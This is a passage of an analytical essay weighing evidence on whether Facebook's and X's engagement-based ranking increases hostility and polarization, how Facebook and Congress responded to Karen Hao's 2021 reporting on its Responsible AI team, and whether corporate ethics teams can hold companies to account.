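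The clearest attempt outside Facebook to separate users' tastes from the effects of ranking is a February 2023 audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets without being told which list each came from. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets typically varied), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24.

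The comparison feed came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, so those choices alone can't explain the difference. Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. So Twitter was promoting political tweets that users reacted to but said they didn't especially want. When the researchers built a feed from the tweets that users said they valued, it contained less hostility towards the users' own political side but about as much towards the other.

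### Effects on polarization

The article's evidence is weakest on whether ranking by engagement changes people. Chris Cox's task force, Common Ground, found a correlation between maximizing engagement and political polarization. It also expected that reducing polarization would lower engagement, and described some of its proposals as "antigrowth". Hao took this episode from the Wall Street Journal, whose reporting Facebook disputed. The word "antigrowth" is strong evidence that people inside Facebook saw a conflict between reducing polarization and growth. The correlation is much weaker evidence that maximizing engagement causes polarization, since people with extreme views may simply use Facebook more.

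Her other main source is a former AI researcher who joined in 2018 and said his team had done "study after study" showing that models that maximize engagement increase polarization. The team tracked what users engaged with and how their positions on issues changed. He said that, whatever the issue, the models learned to show users more extreme views, and the users became measurably more polarized. If the studies were sound, they would support every step of Hao's argument. But Facebook hasn't published them, and the article gives no sample sizes, effect sizes or comparison groups. Americans who used Facebook during those years might have grown further apart for other reasons.

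Hao's most serious example is Myanmar, where false news and hate speech about the Rohingya minority spread on Facebook before and during a genocide. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to keep people from using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". This admission does not show how much the ranking models contributed.

Yann LeCun, from Facebook's basic research lab, responded to the charge about polarization by saying that it began to grow in the United States before Facebook existed and had fallen in other countries where people also use Facebook. The first part is right. Stray and colleagues put the average rise in affective polarization at about 0.6 points a year over the last four decades, on a 100-point scale, and Facebook has existed for only about half of that time. They also note long-term increases in other countries, so the international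 picture is mixed. Where polarization did fall, Facebook evidently wasn't enough to divide a country by itself, but it may have slowed the fall. It may also have added to the older trend in the United States. LeCun's argument shows that Facebook isn't the main cause of polarization everywhere, but Hao's claim was narrower.

Experiments can provide better evidence than comparisons of countries, and the first large ones on Facebook supported LeCun's view. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. In related experiments with Meta, researchers reduced reshared posts, posts from politically like-minded sources, or political ads, and also found no effect on polarization.

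These results are hard to dismiss, but the experiments could have missed some effects. Each experiment changed some people's feeds for up to a few months and left everyone else's alone. If Polish parties attack each other more because Facebook rewards attacks, people in both groups are exposed to the nastier politics, so comparing the groups would not reveal that effect.

A ranking algorithm can also keep affecting what people see after they switch to a chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Turning the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes. Turning it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12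 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and they began following more conservative activists. Someone who later turns the algorithm off will still see posts from accounts it led them to follow, which could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ in other ways from those who hadn't. Gauthier and colleagues also found that turning the algorithm on or off had no effect on affective polarization, so their result is about persuasion rather than division.

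Two other experiments did change hostility, by altering specific kinds of content. Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and used a browser extension to rearrange their feeds for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices, which made up about a tenth of the feed. Pushing these posts down made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and adding more made people 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the national trend in such feelings.

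This is direct evidence that seeing hostile posts increases hostility, at least for a short time. It doesn't show that X's own algorithm has that effect overall. The extension removed about 91% of the targeted posts from view, a much more precise change than switching to a chronological feed. That probably explains why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect where Gauthier and colleagues didn't.

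Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these tests and the one most relevant to Facebook. From September 2024 to February 2025, they again used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. They tried five ways of promoting constructive posts, including ranking by compassion and reasoning and adding news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. Taken together, these reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and the other by 1.5 points out of 100. They had no significant effect on empathy for opponents, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

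These effects are small. With ten main outcomes, one could be statistically significant by chance, though all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what politicians and journalists posted. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect of such a change.

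### From X to Facebook

Findings about what an algorithm promotes don't transfer easily from one platform to another. X is unusually political, its owner can change the ranking at any time, and its formula uses different weights from Facebook's. The Twitter audit shows that ranking by engagement can promote more hostile posts than users ask for. The internal documents and the 2020 experiment are more useful as evidence that Facebook's ranking did so.

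The effect of reading a hostile post should transfer better from X to Facebook, since readers' psychology is much the same on both. But Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose X feeds were at least 5% political, and a Facebook user who mostly sees family photographs has less to gain from a similar change. Stray and colleagues included Facebook, but their main result combines three platforms, so it isn't an estimate for Facebook alone. They also tested a different system from the one Hao investigated. The title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates that news became less visible on Facebook in the intervening years.

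The alternative rankings reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes (about 22 seconds) per user per day but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. The Facebook result fits the task force's warning that less polarization would mean less engagement, although the drop was small.

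## How did Facebook, Congress and critics of corporate ethics teams respond?

Facebook's leaders rejected Hao's conclusion but challenged few of her facts. A spokesperson referred VentureBeat, a technology news site, to a statement by Schroepfer as the company's official response. Schroepfer called the article's core narrative incorrect but, according to VentureBeat, did not try to dispute its facts.

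Schroepfer also replied to Hao on Twitter. She recalled in the Earwolf interview that he was afraid the article would convince people that AI bias wasn't an issue and deter them from working on it. He later told the journalist Casey Newton that this was the wrong Facebook team to attack. Hao objected that she hadn't attacked the team, and had described its members as well-meaning but constrained. That is true of the article's tone, but she also called the team's work "essentially irrelevant" to misinformation, extremism and polarization, and its members could reasonably have taken that badly.

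Hao thought the replies confirmed her story for two reasons. Former employees had told her that Facebook's executives respond only when they feel threatened, and Schroepfer had said nothing that undermined her reporting. The first reason is weak, since an executive might also respond to a damaging article because it is wrong. The second is better, since Schroepfer had set up the team and was well placed to spot mistakes about it.

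LeCun was blunter, tweeting that the article was "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent", as The Next Web (2021) reported. According to *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he thought Hao had misdescribed Quiñonero's role, how his group operated and how Facebook ranked content. VentureBeat reported that Hao and her editor reviewed the claims of inaccuracy and found no factual error, though they were judging their own work.

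LeCun was probably right on a small point about Quiñonero's role, since Facebook was using machine learning on the news feed before Quiñonero arrived. Later, the documents that Haugen copied supported Hao's basic account of ranking, in which predicted comments and shares helped decide a post's position. The complaint about "ill intent" is harder to settle because Hao was generous to the people she interviewed but attributed a motive to Zuckerberg, part of which she inferred from the timing of a meeting.

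LeCun also defended Facebook's record in Myanmar. He said the company had taken down the government's fake accounts, hired Burmese-speaking moderators, and built a translation system so that English-speaking moderators could help. He said it had then developed models that could detect hate speech in any language without much training data. He admitted that Facebook had not acted quickly enough to prevent "some bad things".

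This answer is mostly about moderation, whereas Hao's main complaint was about ranking. But its last part bears on her argument that a moderation model may need thousands or millions of examples before it can recognize something new. If LeCun was right, that was becoming less true of hate speech, though recognizing familiar abuse in another language is easier than recognizing a new falsehood.

The DeepLearning.AI article made the related criticism that Hao had said little about Facebook's efforts to detect and remove hate speech. It cited the company's figure that AI had flagged about 95% of the hate speech removed between July and September 2020. That figure doesn't measure how much hate speech Facebook missed. If users posted 1,000 hateful comments and Facebook removed 100, 95 of which its AI had flagged, the figure would be 95% even though 900 of the comments were still up.

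Some sympathetic retellings got the story wrong, and Facebook would have had a better case against them than against Hao's article. The same newsletter said that the Responsible AI team had developed models to reduce disinformation and that management had then redirected the team. The summary of the Earwolf episode said that Facebook had told its AI teams to stop fighting misinformation. According to Hao's article, other teams built those models, and misinformation was never the Responsible AI team's main focus.

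### The corrections and the publicity campaign

Both corrections to the article had been made by March 25, two weeks after publication, and neither changes its thesis. The correction about when Alao joined the team is trivial, but the one about Kaplan matters more. He had not used Fairness Flow himself, but Hao maintained that members of his team had used a notion of fairness to ask for misinformation models to be retrained, in ways that contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines.

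The correction affects who was to blame because it separates the team's tool from the decisions that reportedly weakened those models. Without it, a reader might have concluded that the team had supplied the tool used to block them.

According to The Next Web, Hao tweeted that Facebook had given her an early draft of a fairness paper, hoping she would include it, and had timed the paper's publication to coincide with her article's. She was almost certainly referring to *Fairness On The Ground*, which Bakalar and colleagues published on the same day as her article. Facebook had expected a different article, one that the paper would complement, so the timing wasn't a reaction to her criticism.

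The company kept promoting the bias work afterwards. In *Teaching fairness to machines*, a Facebook post from that March, the company's chief technology officer called fairness one of the most important fields of AI and introduced a video interview with Alao. Facebook then disputed Hao's phrase "essentially irrelevant" in a March 31 post on Fairness Flow, according to VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*. Facebook acknowledged in the post that its AI systems had responsibilities related to misinformation and polarization as well as privacy and ethics. But Fairness Flow was a poor answer to a complaint about what the ranking models were built to maximize.

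Facebook was also preparing its staff for arguments about polarization. On the day Hao's article appeared, Chris Cox held a webinar on a document that he and Pratiti Raychoudhury, the vice president of research, had posted internally. BuzzFeed News called it a "playbook" for rebutting critics. Cox said it would help employees explain to friends and family over dinner why public perceptions of Facebook were wrong. The document argued that research had not clearly identified social media as a root cause of polarization, and that issue polarization, unlike affective polarization, could be healthy.

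Daniel Kreiss, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told BuzzFeed News that the document generally matched the academic literature, but that this literature didn't get Facebook "entirely off the hook". The document also left out the company's own data, a strange omission for Cox, who had set up the 2017 task force whose findings on engagement and polarization Hao described. A former employee who had studied polarization at Facebook called the memo "corporate gaslighting".

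At the webinar, an employee asked whether Facebook was like a tobacco company funding research to show that its products weren't a problem. Executives replied that Facebook had not funded most of the research. BuzzFeed News found that at least two of the 13 papers and other writings involved collaboration with the company. As many as 11 did not, so the more serious fault was the missing internal research. John Hegeman, who ran the news feed, also said at the webinar that Facebook would demote posts likely to produce unconstructive angry reactions. This was a sensible change, and it suggests that Facebook's ranking contributed to the problem.

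### Dingell's question to Zuckerberg

Hao's article came up in Congress on March 25, two weeks after publication, when two House subcommittees questioned the heads of Facebook, Twitter, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, about extremism and misinformation. The official transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Disinformation Nation* (2023), shows that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, cited "a recent investigative report" in which a former Facebook researcher said that models that maximize engagement increase polarization. Dingell didn't name Hao, but MIT Technology Review's *Mark Zuckerberg still won’t address the root cause of Facebook’s misinformation problem* (2021) confirms that she meant Hao's article.

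Dingell then asked Zuckerberg to say, yes or no, whether he still maintained, as in his 2018 chart, that content was likely to receive more engagement the closer it came to violating Facebook's standards. Zuckerberg called this "a nuanced topic" and did not answer yes or no. He said that people didn't want to see misinformation or divisive content. He added that they might be more likely to click on it in the short term, but that it was bad for the business, which he said he ran with a view to the next 10 or 20 years.

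Zuckerberg conceded most of what Dingell asked about with this answer, because a click is engagement. His main defense was that Facebook had a commercial reason to resist the effect. Some evidence supports this, since users stayed just as active when Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions. But according to Anna Stepanov, he wouldn't extend another change that reduced false content if it also reduced engagement much, so he apparently sometimes put engagement ahead of his long-term interest in a healthier feed.

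Dingell also asked Zuckerberg whether he agreed with the company's annual filing, which listed the ability to keep users engaged as the first risk to its products. He said that was generally right. He added that ending recommendations of political groups probably wouldn't reduce engagement meaningfully, but that Facebook had done so by cutting the viewing of viral videos by about 50 million hours a day. When she asked if he would oppose a law giving regulators access to social media algorithms, he said that more transparency was important, but that it was difficult to separate the algorithms from the private data they used.

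Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, entered Hao's article in the hearing record. This is weak evidence that he agreed with it, because he submitted a long list of documents that also included an article from Breitbart News. Many Republicans at the hearing were mainly worried that the companies were censoring conservatives, a complaint that Hao believed had shaped the Responsible AI team's priorities.

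### Can a company's own ethics team hold it to account?

Hao's article appeared during a dispute about AI ethics teams at Google. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Google later fired the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell. The week Hao's article came out, a group of Google employees asked Congress and state lawmakers to protect whistleblowers who work on AI ethics. According to VentureBeat, Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, had warned that companies could hire the most talented researchers and then muzzle them.

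Gebru's dispute with Google concerned research that criticized the company's technology, while Hao described a Facebook team that was free to work on a problem its leaders liked and had little reason to take up others. This kind of control is less visible because nobody has to censor anything. Hao reported that Facebook tied performance reviews and salaries to completing projects, so employees learned to drop the ones that met resistance.

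Hao concluded from her reporting that self-regulation doesn't work. She blamed incentives rather than bad people, telling Earwolf that companies exist to grow and make a profit, and will keep doing that unless a regulator gives them a reason to do something else. She told Hickey that even fairness work could be "perverted" if it served growth, and that the change in incentives would have to come from outside.

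She went further on Twitter, writing that Facebook had "only ever moved" on issues because of external regulation or in anticipation of it. That is too strong, or at least very hard to test, because anything a company does under constant threat of regulation can be described as anticipating it. Facebook had begun work on Fairness Flow before the Republican campaign of 2018, and its own data scientists prompted the change to angry reactions. Hao's weaker claim is more convincing. Employees can identify a problem and sometimes fix it, but they can't rely on the company to accept a fix that requires a large sacrifice.

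Rumman Chowdhury, whose startup Parity advised companies on responsible AI, read the team's documentation and told Hao that the work seemed "oddly removed" from Facebook's products and the questions people were asking about them. Ellery Roberts Biddle said that "responsible AI" meant whatever a company decided it wanted to care about: "We'll make up the terms and then we'll follow them."

Facebook's next statement on the subject illustrates Biddle's point. In June 2021, the company set out "five pillars" of responsible AI (Facebook, 2021). In the introduction, it named privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency among the hard questions that AI raised. It also said, accurately, that it used AI to tackle misinformation, but didn't mention that other AI systems on the platform might be spreading it.

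There is still a reasonable case for internal teams. They can see data and unfinished products that outsiders can't, and someone at the company has to turn a legal duty or a principle into working software. *Social Engagement vs. Social Good* accepted much of Hao's account but drew the opposite lesson, that teams like Responsible AI were crucial and that business leaders should give them authority to set technical priorities and limits. The founders of SAIL had wanted something similar. The proposal assumes that leaders will hand over this authority even though its use could cost them money.

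An example from Hao's article shows why outsiders need information as well. Facebook's leaders strongly supported a project to predict, from comments on live videos, whether the person filming was at risk of suicide. Trained reviewers could then call emergency services. The project needed no change to the ranking models and hardly affected engagement. A former researcher dismissed it as "more of a PR stunt" because such predictions were nearly impossible to make in time. Facebook replied that the team had identified people at risk and increased the number of wellness checks. Facebook may have been right, and the project may have saved lives, but the company didn't release data on how accurate the predictions were or how many checks involved real emergencies.

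Interview studies suggest that Facebook's problems were fairly typical. Rakova, Yang and colleagues, including Chowdhury, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Practitioners commonly complained that nobody was accountable for the work, incentives were misaligned, and companies acted only in response to outside pressure. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers trying to bring ethics into product development for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). These workers struggled to get attention before product launches and to express ethical goals in the metrics their companies rewarded. They also lost contacts and knowledge in frequent reorganizations. Interviews are a good way to learn how the work feels and where it gets stuck, but they can't show how much harm the teams prevented, and people with grievances may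 be more willing to talk.

Hao herself suggested that the US government fund more AI research through the National Science Foundation. She told Earwolf that policymakers could consult few experts who didn't depend on technology companies, because universities also relied on the companies' money. Independent research would help, but outsiders would still need access to Facebook's data to check most of what she reported.

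### What happened to the team

Quiñonero left Facebook in September 2021. Schroepfer announced the same month that he would step down (Wagner, 2021, *Facebook chief technology officer Schroepfer to step down*). Quiñonero later worked at LinkedIn and then at OpenAI, where he led the Preparedness team, which assesses whether new models could cause severe harm. In 2025 he became OpenAI's head of recruiting.

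In June 2022 the company, by then called Meta, moved the Responsible AI team into its Social Impact group as part of a wider reorganization of its AI work. The team was still active the following January, when Meta (2023) described the team's work on bias in ad delivery, transparency, and giving people more control over what they saw. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta was breaking up the team and moving most of its members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI.

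Breaking up the central team was a loss by the standard Schroepfer had given Hao. He expected product teams to take on more of the responsible AI work, but said the company would still need the central team to keep up with the latest research. Moving specialists into product teams can still be a good idea, since they may have more influence where engineers make the decisions.

Meta's settlement with the Justice Department over housing ads ran until June 2026, so the company's obligations outlasted the team and a reorganization couldn't end them. This supports Hao's view of regulation better than anything in her article, although the settlement's targets covered only a narrow problem.

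It is unclear how much internal oversight remains. Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, led a team that built mandatory training on how employees' choices affected different communities. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026) writes that internal teams can do great good if the company empowers them, but suggests that most of the responsible technology teams are gone. He expects Meta to answer that other people are doing the work, which is what Facebook told Hao about misinformation in 2021. Austin is obviously attached to the kind of team he ran, and he wonders how many of those employees are left but gives no count.

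Austin was responding to an August 2026 manifesto in which Zuckerberg said that AI agents should share the goals and values of their users, not those of the company. Austin asks what happens if a user values harassment or misinformation. A similar question applied to Facebook's ranking models because they gave people more of what they reacted to.
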